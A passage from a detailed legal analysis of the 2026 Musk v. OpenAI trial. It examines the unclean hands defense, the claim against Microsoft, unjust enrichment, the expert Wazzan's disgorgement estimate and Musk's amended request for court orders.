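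The 2017 plan was never adopted, so it could not breach a trust or change its terms. It was useful to OpenAI as evidence that the founders had never ruled out a for-profit arm, which Musk had largely conceded in his first complaint. The main disagreement was over how large the for-profit could become and who would benefit from it. The 2017 documents do not show that Musk had set a limit on either.

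### Unclean hands and xAI

OpenAI also raised the defense of unclean hands, which would have applied even if it had breached the trust. Under this doctrine, a court can refuse equitable relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. At trial, OpenAI based the defense on Musk's efforts to hire its employees for a competing AI business, according to Law360.

Savitt's questions about this went back to 2017, when Musk was still on OpenAI's board and owed it a duty of loyalty. He pointed out that Musk had helped recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla, and showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Musk replied that "it's a free world". When his own lawyer questioned him, Musk said he had hired Karpathy only after Karpathy had decided to leave, and that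 as far as he knew Neuralink had not poached anyone, Robertson (2026) reported.

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 as a for-profit company, gave OpenAI a second line of attack. He had asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep most evidence about it from the jury. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's second pretrial order, she called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because it bore on his credibility and his financial motives. She let OpenAI ask how xAI was organized and how far the two companies competed, but would not allow a "mini-trial" about its articles of incorporation. The jury also heard about his 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, which he had made together with several for-profit investors.

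Savitt asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and then agreed that xAI had the same problem. Gonzalez Rogers remarked on the irony of his position several times when the jury was out of the room.

Musk's hypocrisy, if that is what it was, does not amount to unclean hands, because the misconduct must be closely connected to the claim and starting a for-profit company in 2023 did not violate any duty to OpenAI. The recruiting evidence fits the doctrine better because Musk was a director at the time, but it concerns only a few people and has little to do with how OpenAI used his donations. Refusing relief because of Musk's behavior would also have punished the charity, since he had promised that any money would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

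### The claim against Microsoft

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting OpenAI's breach, though Microsoft owed him no duty of its own. If found liable, Microsoft would be responsible for OpenAI's whole breach, not just its own part in it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023 and built supercomputers for OpenAI, so its help was easy to identify, and the dispute was mostly about what it knew.

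The law requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong. A "hunch that something fishy was going on" is not enough, though a plaintiff can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Musk's best evidence was an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered in the email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

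Musk also had notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives. The notes recorded a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI, and Nadella's comment that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". These notes and Altman's 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from control persuaded Gonzalez Rogers that a jury could find Microsoft knew, or must have known, that its money was helping a breach.

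In his email, Scott foresaw the donors' likely objection a year before OpenAI LP existed. But he was guessing at what they wanted, and he did not mention any terms attached to their gifts. Microsoft pointed out that no witness had testified to telling it about a duty to Musk. OpenAI had also stated in each investment agreement with Microsoft that the deal would not violate any obligation to anyone else. Because OpenAI wanted the money, those statements are weak proof that no duty existed, but they are fairly good evidence of what Microsoft believed.

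At trial, Microsoft called Scott and its head of corporate development to testify that its checks before investing had turned up no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary. Its lead lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that Microsoft had never known of any conditions on Musk's gifts because "they do not exist." Cohen later told The American Lawyer (2026) that Microsoft became involved only after Musk had abandoned OpenAI. Microsoft did invest only after Musk left, but in 2016 it had given OpenAI discounted computing power in exchange for being named as a sponsor. An internal presentation from August of that year described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed Musk as co-chair.

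Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a lab that nobody else was willing to fund. He called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the GPT-3 license or the 2023 investment. Nadella said no each time, and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers.

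Molo used Nadella's cross-examination to show how much Microsoft stood to gain. In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, referring to how IBM lost control of the personal computer business to its software supplier. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. That figure equals the sum of the three caps, so it was probably the most Microsoft could receive at first rather than a forecast. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

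He also testified that after the board fired Altman in 2023, he objected to two possible new directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested later joined the board. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. All this shows that Microsoft had influence and a strong commercial motive, but not that it knew about a breach.

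Musk's own testimony weakened this claim. Before trial, his lawyers contended that every Microsoft investment had assisted the breach, but Musk testified that he had not objected to the first two, which left only the $10 billion deal of 2023. Cohen argued that Microsoft's money had helped OpenAI succeed and had not helped anyone betray a trust. He reminded jurors that Sutskever had compared the progress in OpenAI's technology from 2018 to 2024 with the difference between an ant and a cat.

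The jury decided none of these issues, and answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). The jurors found that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late, so under the form's instructions they skipped the questions about liability, Microsoft's role and unclean hands, according to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*.

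## Unjust enrichment and Musk's "essentially free funding"

In his second claim at trial, Musk argued that the defendants had received something from him that they could not fairly keep. This claim did not depend on a trust, and it might be true even if his donations carried no enforceable terms. Exlitem reported that it appeared on the verdict form as "restitution based on unjust enrichment", where restitution means giving back a benefit or its value.

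### From unjust enrichment to quasi-contract

In the January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had to prove that the defendants received a benefit, that it came at his expense, and that they kept it unjustly. The first two are mostly questions of fact. The third is much harder to decide, because if judges could apply the word "unjust" freely, they could undo any transaction that one side came to regret.

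California law limits that freedom. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI quoted a federal decision that unjust enrichment "is not a standalone cause of action" under state law. On that view, the phrase only describes a result, and the plaintiff still needs a recognized legal ground for recovering the money. Federal judges usually supply one by reading the claim as quasi-contract, the obligation a court imposes when the parties made no real contract. They follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Astiana v. Hain Celestial* (2015), which lets a court impose a quasi-contract if the defendant got the benefit through "mistake, fraud, coercion, or request". The precedents are not entirely consistent, and Gonzalez Rogers also quoted a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that treats unjust enrichment as "an independent cause of action". But she applied the quasi-contract rule to both OpenAI and Microsoft.

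A court that imposes a quasi-contract makes one party give up what it should not keep. The name is misleading, because the court is not enforcing any agreement between the parties. Unlike fraud, the claim can succeed even against someone who took the money honestly. It also differs from breach of trust, because a trust binds the property from the moment of the gift, and the remedy for a breach returns the property to its charitable use. Restitution normally goes to the plaintiff, but Musk had promised to pass any recovery to OpenAI's nonprofit, which was also a defendant on this claim.

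### The testimony of 29 April

Musk gave his best-known summary of the claim on 29 April 2026, his second day on the stand, when his own lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him. Metz and Isaac report in *Elon Musk says he 'was a fool' to provide OpenAI's early funding* that he called himself a fool for funding other people's startup, much as he had in his September 2017 email. "I gave them $38 million of essentially free funding," he said, "to create what would become an $800 billion company."

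Other reporters quoted the sentence a little differently. WYSU's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) also has "essentially free funding" but ends the quote with "an $800 billion for-profit company". In Courthouse News' *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman 'stole a charity' in OpenAI feud*, Musk says he gave "$38 million for a nonprofit", without the word "free". The difference matters a little because "for a nonprofit" states a purpose, unlike "free funding".

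The testimony supported the first two elements, that OpenAI had received a benefit and that Musk had paid for it. The $800 billion figure was meant to make the result look unjust, but the size of a gain does not show that it was unfair. For example, a donor who helps start a hospital has no claim on it merely because it becomes rich.

The word "free" also helped OpenAI's case. Musk meant that an investor would have received shares for the same money and he had received none. But money given for nothing in return is a gift. When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in it. He testified that Altman offered him equity after Microsoft's 2023 investment and that he refused because "it felt like a bribe". A donor who cared about the charity might do the same, but having turned down a stake, Musk can't easily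 complain that he went unrewarded.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt began his cross-examination with the amount Musk had donated. Musk had posted in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, Bloomberg reported, and had given the same figure in his deposition. Savitt also asked about an early pledge of as much as $1 billion. Musk avoided the question until Gonzalez Rogers told him to answer it, and then said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and put the total value at more than $100 million.

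The unmet pledge did little damage to this claim, since Musk had still given something, even if it was less than he promised. The reply about reputation and ideas was a bigger problem. In January Gonzalez Rogers had let the claim proceed partly because it did not concern Musk's services. For the court to count his recruiting and advice, Musk would probably have had to show that both sides expected OpenAI to pay him for them, and nobody says they did.

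Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk accuses lawyer of trying to trick him in high-stakes trial* reported that Savitt also asked about the tax benefits Musk got from his donations. Musk answered that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me". At the top federal rate, a donor who can use the full deduction saves more than a third of the gift, so the donations may have cost Musk well under $38 million. A donor who claims a deduction also tells the tax authorities that he expects nothing substantial in return.

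### Who received the benefit

The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., clearly received a benefit. It had told Musk to send his first donations through YC.org. Since he always gave through intermediaries, one could argue that OpenAI benefited at their expense rather than his. Gonzalez Rogers had rejected a similar argument about standing, and she did not revisit it here.

The claim is harder to make against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI Group PBC. The jury form named all three along with the nonprofit, but Musk's donations did not go to them. OpenAI Group did not exist until 2025, five years after his last payment. He had to argue that the business now holds what his money helped to build, and that Brockman's $30 billion stake came out of it. Altman has no direct stake, so the link between Musk's donations and any benefit to him is even less direct.

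The claim also requires that the defendants kept the benefit. OpenAI had long since spent the cash, so Musk had to point to the technology and trained staff his money had helped pay for. Other donors, and later Microsoft, had helped pay for those too.

### When a gift becomes unjust to keep

Musk's greatest difficulty was that he had made gifts, and a completed gift belongs to the recipient. The law does not normally let donors take their money back when a cause later disappoints them, because a charity could then never safely spend a donation.

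*Astiana*'s four grounds (coercion, fraud, mistake and request) are meant to identify the exceptions. Nobody coerced Musk. Fraud was no longer available on this claim after his lawyers conceded at the 7 January 2026 hearing that they were relying on quasi-contract instead. A mistake would normally have to concern a fact that existed when he gave, such as whether OpenAI was then a nonprofit, which it was. A wrong prediction about what OpenAI would become is not usually enough. The remaining ground was request, and OpenAI had asked for the money, but every charity that runs an appeal does the same, so a request alone cannot make it unjust to keep the donations.

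Musk needed something more, and the most promising option was a shared understanding that later failed. Engagement gifts are a familiar example. Under California's Civil Code, someone who gives a ring on the assumption that a wedding will follow can recover it if the other person refuses to marry. Keeping the ring is unfair because both people knew why it was given and that reason no longer holds. This is so even though the giver did not expect to be paid for it, and the couple need not have signed anything. The giver of an ordinary birthday present can't recover it this way, even if the couple separate a week later, because the gift did not depend on their staying together.

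Musk's testimony fits this pattern in some respects. On 28 April he told the jury that OpenAI was meant to be a charity "that does not benefit any individual person", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). He said he could have started it as a for-profit but chose not to. Two days later he acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donation, and said he had relied on OpenAI's mission and his reading of its charter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

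That answer hurt his trust claim, which required him to have expressed terms of his own. It does less harm to the unjust enrichment claim, because people seldom write down what they all take for granted. But if a common belief that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit entitled Musk to restitution, the people who gave the other $95 million or so between 2016 and 2020 would have an equally good claim.

It is also much harder to tell whether Musk's understanding failed than whether a wedding took place. According to Local News Matters, he testified that he had no objection to a for-profit subsidiary that served the nonprofit, but that OpenAI's had become the "main event". By his own account, then, the understanding allowed a business of some size, and the business grew too big. Musk would have had to show that Altman and Brockman shared his view of how big it could get. In their 2017 assurances, they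 said they supported the nonprofit structure, but the founders had discussed a large for-profit that same autumn.

The nonprofit also still exists. Brunson, the Loyola law professor, told Fortune that without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, "it's hard to see how he was defrauded". Brunson was discussing fraud, though, and unjust enrichment can require less than an explicit promise. In the same article, Fortune wrongly wrote that the nonprofit "retains all the upside" from the subsidiary. The nonprofit's stake after the 2025 restructuring was 26 percent, and Musk's complaint was largely about the other 74 percent.

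Musk's rent payments may be the best part of his case. He paid for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, but in 2019 OpenAI had moved all its employees to its for-profit subsidiary. Unless those employees worked elsewhere, Musk was for some of that time a charitable donor paying to house a company with profit-seeking investors. In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI had told those investors to treat their contributions "in the spirit of a donation", yet they got a share of the profits and Musk did not. A jury could well have found that unfair. OpenAI would have answered that Musk knew about the subsidiary from Altman's emails and kept paying, though the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how much had moved into it.

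### OpenAI's objections at summary judgment

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to end this claim before trial. Apart from timing, she addressed two objections, and rejected both.

OpenAI first argued that Musk's unjust enrichment claim duplicated his other claims. California lets a plaintiff seek restitution in quasi-contract if he chooses "not to sue in tort", but Musk was also suing for fraud, constructive fraud and breach of trust over what OpenAI called the same conduct. The complaint's wording helped OpenAI's argument, because the section on unjust enrichment alleged that the defendants had solicited Musk's money "under the false pretense" that they would use it for charity, which sounds like fraud.

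Gonzalez Rogers replied that the two claims had different foundations. The fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman told Musk before and after he donated. The quasi-contract claim, she wrote, alleged an implied agreement whose terms OpenAI had not followed. That distinguishes it from fraud but makes it very similar to the implied contract claim that Musk had given up in October. If the agreement was real, quasi-contract was the wrong claim, and if it wasn't, it is hard to see which terms OpenAI broke. The claim could still make sense if the founders had an understanding too loose to be a contract but definite enough to make it unfair for OpenAI to keep the money. She did not explain the claim that way, and a jury might have struggled to apply that reading.

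She also compared the unjust enrichment claim only with the fraud claim, although OpenAI had objected that it overlapped with the trust claim as well. After Musk dropped the fraud claim in April 2026, the overlap with the trust claim remained. It was considerable, because both claims concerned the same gifts and the same change in OpenAI.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had never expected compensation. It relied on cases about quantum meruit, a quasi-contract claim for the reasonable value of work done for someone else. The worker must show that both sides expected payment, because otherwise people could charge for favors no one had requested. OpenAI said that Musk could not have expected payment for a charitable contribution, and that expecting a charity to respect conditions differs from expecting it to pay.

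The closest case it cited was *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, a 2023 California appeals court decision. Coleman said he had donated services to a university on the condition that it keep a campus permanently. The court refused to let him recover the value of the services and called his suit an attempt to enforce "the terms of a conditional donation". It added that it knew of no authority for recovering conditional donations to a nonprofit in this way.

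Gonzalez Rogers quickly rejected the objection, writing that quantum meruit concerns services and that Musk was suing over money, so the rule about expected payment did not apply. She also noted that OpenAI had seemed to abandon the point in its reply brief before raising it again at the hearing. Her distinction is sound but limited. A person who sends money to the wrong bank account can recover it without having expected payment for services. But she did not mention *Coleman*, and the *Coleman* court's remark about conditional donations seems to cover cash as easily as labor. *Coleman* is unpublished and did not bind her, but it is closer to Musk's facts than anything she cited.

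OpenAI also argued that if Musk lacked standing to enforce a charitable trust, he could not avoid the problem by bringing the same grievance as an unjust enrichment claim. It cited a Utah decision against donors who had sued Brigham Young University over its use of their gifts. The argument failed because Gonzalez Rogers had already found that Musk had standing, so she did not need to discuss it. The argument would matter again if an appeals court disagreed with her on standing.

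### Why the claim against Microsoft failed

Musk had brought the same claim against Microsoft, and Gonzalez Rogers ended it in the January ruling. She wrote that he had not cited any evidence, or even alleged, that Microsoft "obtained any benefit directly" from him, so there was no relationship from which a court could imply a contract. Microsoft profited from technology that his donations had helped start, but it got its rights to that technology from OpenAI, in deals worth billions of dollars.

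The claim was also redundant. At the hearing, Musk's lawyers conceded that it rested on the same evidence as the aiding and abetting claim and sought the same relief. California allows restitution and disgorgement as remedies for aiding and abetting, so Musk could still ask for Microsoft's profits.

The ruling may still have left Musk with the harder of his two claims to prove. His lawyers had argued that unjust enrichment required only that Microsoft should have known about the breach, while aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether they were right.

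Her reasoning about Microsoft also raises a question about the remaining defendants. Like Microsoft, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI Group did not receive Musk's donations directly, yet she grouped them with the nonprofit as "OpenAI defendants" and did not ask what each had obtained from him. Musk could have answered that Altman and Brockman ran the charity that took his money, and that OpenAI Group holds what the money bought. Those connections to his donations are closer than Microsoft's but still indirect.

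## The money and the court orders Musk sought

In January 2026 Musk asked for up to $134 billion over his $38 million in gifts to OpenAI. By the time the trial opened in April, he wanted none of the money for himself and was asking the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's restructuring.

### Taking a gain instead of repaying a loss

Musk asked for disgorgement, which is based on the defendant's gain rather than the claimant's loss. Compensation for his loss would have given him roughly his $38 million plus interest.

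A court can order a wrongdoer to hand over the profit as well as repay the loss, usually on the grounds that the wrongdoer could otherwise keep the profit. If a trustee takes $1,000 from a trust and buys shares that rise to $50,000, repaying only the $1,000 would leave the trustee $49,000 richer. The court can order the trustee to hand over that profit too, even if the trust would have left the money in a bank.

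Section 51 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, another American Law Institute summary, sets the amount owed at "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". That measure applies to people who knowingly do wrong and to fiduciaries who breach their duties. The claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of the profit, and the defendant bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. The rule on uncertainty favored Musk, since nobody could say exactly what his early money had done for OpenAI.

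A California court applied the same measure in *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), which U.S. District Judge Gonzalez Rogers discussed in her second pretrial order. The defendants had helped a company's founders breach their duties to the plaintiff and had bought stock in the company. The court held that they were liable to give up their gain from that purchase. The case mattered most for Microsoft, which had received nothing directly from Musk but had invested in OpenAI.

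The word "attributable" makes this rule hard to apply. In the trustee example, all the profit came from the trust's money. OpenAI's value came partly from Microsoft's billions and years of work by OpenAI's staff, so Musk needed an expert to say how much of it came from him.

### Wazzan's estimate

That expert was C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist. On 16 January 2026, the day after he survived summary judgment, Musk filed a notice of remedies based on Wazzan's report. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) gives the amounts as $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. Musk also asked for punitive damages and an injunction, but did not specify the injunction's terms. He did not name an amount for Altman or Brockman to pay.

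OpenAI later summarized the calculation behind its own share of the bill:

1. Wazzan took the current value of the for-profit business.
2. He multiplied it by the share of the business that the nonprofit owned.
3. He multiplied the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions, which he put at 50 to 75 percent.

The value in the first step was roughly $500 billion, PYMNTS reported. Most of the argument was about the last step. Wazzan based his range on four factors:

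- Musk's share of the money donated to OpenAI before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for Musk in a 2017 "cap table", a list of who would own what in the for-profit that the founders were discussing
- Musk's current stake in xAI
- Musk's nonmonetary contributions, such as recruiting

Musk's lawyers defended the amount he sought by comparing him to an early investor in a startup, who may make "gains many orders of magnitude greater" than the original investment. Musk had no shares, and disgorgement doesn't require them, but it does require that a wrong produced the gain, which the comparison leaves out.

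Two of the four factors, the cap table and the xAI stake, concern how much of a company Musk might own rather than how much his gifts added to a charity. The donation factor depends heavily on its cutoff date, since Musk gave less than a third of the charitable contributions OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. The nonmonetary factor fits badly with the January ruling, in which Gonzalez Rogers let the unjust enrichment claim go forward partly because it did not concern Musk's services.

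Wazzan was asked at his deposition how much of the wrongful gains he had calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, and he answered, "All of it." So in January, Musk was asking for up to $109 billion to be paid to him by the same charity he accused OpenAI of betraying.

### The attack on the method

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the estimate out of the trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may admit an expert's opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. In January the companies' lawyers called Wazzan's method "made up" and said Musk was seeking as much as 2,900 times what he had put in, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). That multiple matches the top figure for OpenAI alone, and including Microsoft would raise it to about 3,500.

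The two companies made their case most fully in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), which they filed jointly on 6 February. They argued that Wazzan had used no accepted method to reach the 50 to 75 percent. He had conceded that his third step was something "you wouldn't find" in a textbook. Musk's lawyers said Wazzan had used well-accepted principles of finance, but the companies replied that he had never identified any.

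They also accused Wazzan of choosing convenient factors, because he had cited Musk's stakes in five companies and then used only the largest, in xAI. Musk's lawyers answered that founding an AI startup was more relevant than running a car company. That is reasonable, but Wazzan did not know how much capital Musk had put into xAI or whether Musk had an executive role there, so he had little basis for saying what Musk had received the stake for.

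The cap table was no better as evidence, because the founders never agreed on it and Musk's percentage assumed that he would invest $100 million in the new company, which he did not do. Musk's side called it a proposal by Brockman and Sutskever. If so, it is some evidence of how two founders saw him in 2017, although they were proposing shares in a company they hoped he would fund.

Wazzan also had not explained how the four factors produced a number. Asked how much of his range came from Musk's donations, he said, "All of it." Asked whether Musk's nonmonetary contributions therefore accounted for none of it, he said, "All of it is attributed to all of it. I haven't parsed it out." He had written that comparing Musk's contributions with those of others was "necessary", but he had assigned no percentage to Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees. "The other guys would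 reside in the piece that's left over," he said. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was.

This looks like the most damaging of the companies' objections. An expert can reasonably use judgment to value something as vague as a founder's reputation, but a share of a whole depends on what everyone else contributed. Musk's lawyers correctly pointed out that the defendants' own experts had offered no way to value nonmonetary contributions either, but this did not help much because Musk had the burden of proving the method reliable.

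The companies also objected that Wazzan had treated everything the defendants gained after OpenAI created its for-profit as wrongful, without separating out gains that the alleged breach didn't cause. For Microsoft, he had added 26.2 percent of the value of its share in the business. The companies said this counted some of the money twice, because his main calculation was already supposed to cover all the wrongful gains.

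### Why the judge admitted it

At the pretrial hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers said of the report, "Do I find it convincing? Not really, not particularly persuasive." She still admitted it in her order of 25 March, writing that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was unreliable or based on too few facts, not whether she agreed with him.

The judge found that Wazzan had explained why each factor was relevant and had drawn on financial literature and his experience of funding startups through his venture capital firm. She excused the lack of an accepted method because valuing Silicon Valley startups involves unusual factors and the facts of Musk's claims were fairly new. If Wazzan had picked factors that suited Musk, that affected the weight of his testimony, not its admissibility. On causation, she held that a damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and leave other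 witnesses to prove what the wrong caused. She said double counting could be addressed after the trial, writing that "Musk cannot double recover" and that the separate figures for OpenAI and Microsoft only gave him options.

Most of this reasoning is standard, but she gave little support for her answer on comparison. She wrote that the record contradicted the claim that Wazzan had failed to compare Musk with others, and cited a few paragraphs of his report. She did not mention his deposition, in which he said he had not worked out anyone else's contribution. The companies had also stressed *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision holding that there is no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony. She cited *Engilis* for the general test, but relied on older cases to find that the choice of factors affected the testimony's weight, not its admissibility.

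Microsoft had argued separately that it should owe only what its own conduct had produced. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because someone who aids a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. She quoted a comment in the Restatement of Torts that such a defendant must answer "for harm to which the aiding and abetting made a contribution". The companies had quoted the same comment with the word "only" in front, and her quotation has an ellipsis in place of that word. She partly addressed their concern by letting the jury decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm.

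### Why there could be no punitive damages

Musk's lawyers had argued that disgorgement was a legal remedy in this case, like ordinary damages, because he was asking for a sum of money in return for a benefit that the defendants had received from him. That classification could have given him a binding jury verdict on the amount and let him seek punitive damages. On 31 March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the $134 billion claim was equitable and that Musk could not seek punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026).

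After that ruling, a jury could only advise on the money. Musk had to persuade the judge to accept Wazzan's figures, and she had already said that she was not persuaded.

### The notice of 7 April

A week later Musk changed what he was asking for. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, promised not to seek any remedy "directed to benefiting himself personally". If he won, he would ask the judge for five orders:

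1. A permanent injunction would hold the nonprofit and its for-profit companies to safety-first development, open research and broad public benefit. The court would keep authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected those commitments.
2. Altman would lose his seat on the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman would lose their positions as officers of the for-profit.
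3. Altman and Brockman would give the charity all the equity and other personal benefits they had obtained from the for-profit business.
4. Everyone else who had gained at the charity's expense, including Microsoft, would return those gains to it.
5. OpenAI would have to undo its for-profit conversion and its restructuring as a public benefit corporation. Musk called this the most fundamental of the five.

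The notice contains no dollar figure. Musk relied mainly on section 5142 of California's Corporations Code for the court's power to make these orders. That section allows a plaintiff with standing to sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust.

The new demands suited the story Musk wanted to tell much better than the old ones, because his claim that others looted a charity is easier to believe if he wants the money returned to it. OpenAI replied on 10 April that he had changed his demands for this purpose, and that the notice was part of a "preplanned press attack". It pointed out that within minutes of the filing, the *Wall Street Journal* had quoted Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of his complaint from the start.

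OpenAI was right that Musk's position on the money had changed. In January he had described gains that he himself was "now entitled to disgorge", and at the March hearing his lawyers had confirmed that he wanted the same remedy on all four claims. OpenAI was less convincing when it called the court orders a surprise. Musk had written in January that he would ask for an injunction after trial, and he had been trying to block OpenAI's conversion since 2024. But he had not specified the orders. When OpenAI asked him to, he refused and promised to cover remedies in his proposed jury instructions, which, according to OpenAI, he never did.

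### Whether the judge could have made the orders

The change left a gap in Musk's evidence. Among the OpenAI defendants, Wazzan had measured only the nonprofit's gains, and he had testified that he had not analyzed the others' profits. If the money went to the nonprofit, the larger part of his estimate would be a payment from the nonprofit to itself. Microsoft's $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion could still have gone to the nonprofit. So could Brockman's equity, though Wazzan had offered no method for deciding how much of it was wrongfully gained.

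To support the removals, Musk cited two California cases about veterans' charities, both brought by the state attorney general. OpenAI argued that under section 5223 of the Corporations Code only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these. The argument was strong, but slightly at odds with OpenAI's earlier claim that section 5142 of the same code did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation.

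The injunction Musk sought would have required Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide, indefinitely, whether each new model or funding round was open and safe enough. OpenAI said this would put a federal judge in charge of its business and displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Safety was also not one of the two terms Musk had relied on in January.

Musk's most drastic request was to unwind the restructuring. OpenAI objected that the restructuring would be six months old by the trial and that investors and business partners had arranged their affairs around it. Musk had not tried to stop it in October 2025 or amended his complaint to challenge it afterward. In March, his lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had told Gonzalez Rogers that he would not go into the restructuring in "a great deal of detail". Molo had also persuaded her to exclude most of the evidence about the attorneys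 general's review, which OpenAI would have needed to defend the restructuring.

Musk's best precedent on delay was *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN*, in which an appeals court upheld an order to unwind a merger even though the plaintiff had sued four years after it closed. But that case, like the other two he cited on unwinding, was about competition. Unwinding a merger separates two businesses that used to be separate. It is less clear which earlier structure OpenAI would have gone back to. Undoing only the 2025 transaction would have restored the capped-profit structure, with Microsoft's $13 billion still invested. Musk asked for a "bona fide public charity", which would have meant undoing steps back to 2019, including Microsoft investments that he later told the jury he had not objected to.

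### The figures in the press

After 7 April, journalists had no current total from Musk, and most kept using versions of the January range. Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) had given that range as $79 billion to $134 billion, the sum of his separate demands on OpenAI and Microsoft. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported on the first day of trial that Musk had originally wanted more than $100 billion, but that any award was likely to be much smaller after the pretrial rulings.

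The largest figures appeared on the day of the verdict. Michigan Public (2026) and Fortune reported a possible payment to the nonprofit of up to $150 billion. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) gave the figure as "hundreds of billions". That phrase resembles a line in Musk's complaint about the defendants' total gains, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026).

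| Figure | Where and when | What it most likely is |
|---|---|---|
| $109.43 billion | ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 1 February 2026 | Top of the January range for OpenAI alone |
| More than $100 billion | ABC7 News, 27 April 2026 | A rounded version of the January demand |
| $79 billion to $134 billion | Bloomberg, 17 January 2026 | January range for OpenAI and Microsoft together |
| About $130 billion | CNN, carried by ABC7 News, 28 April 2026 | Top of the combined range, rounded down |
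| Up to $150 billion | Fortune and Michigan Public, 18 May 2026 | Matches no total in either notice; perhaps the combined range rounded up or updated |
| "Hundreds of billions" | Washington Examiner, 18 May 2026 | The complaint's description of the defendants' gains, not Wazzan's estimate |

The best-documented figure is the $79 billion to $134 billion that Musk demanded for himself in January. He named the charity as the recipient in April, so reports that he wanted $134 billion for the charity combine his January amount with his April request.

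### What was left for the judge

If the advisory jury had sided with Musk, Gonzalez Rogers would still have had to decide whether to accept its findings, how much each defendant had gained through the breach, and which of the five orders to issue, if any. ABC7 News reported that by the end of closing arguments, she had not yet ruled on how far Musk could pursue the nonmonetary orders, and nobody had explained how the money would reach the charity.

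The judge's refusal of a preliminary injunction in 2025 did not settle any of this. She called the request "extraordinary and rarely granted" because Musk wanted the case's final result early, on a thin record and without a trial. After a full trial and a finding of breach, that objection would no longer have applied.

The judge scheduled the remedies phase to begin on Monday 18 May, the same day the jury started deliberating, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). The parties had fought over whether a jury could hear Wazzan's estimate, but now the judge alone would consider it. The website devtake, which credits reporters from the *Washington Post*, quotes her telling one of Musk's experts, "Your analysis seems to be devoid of connection to the underlying facts." Devtake doesn't name the expert, but it presents the remark as criticism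 of the damages method, and Wazzan was Musk's only damages expert.

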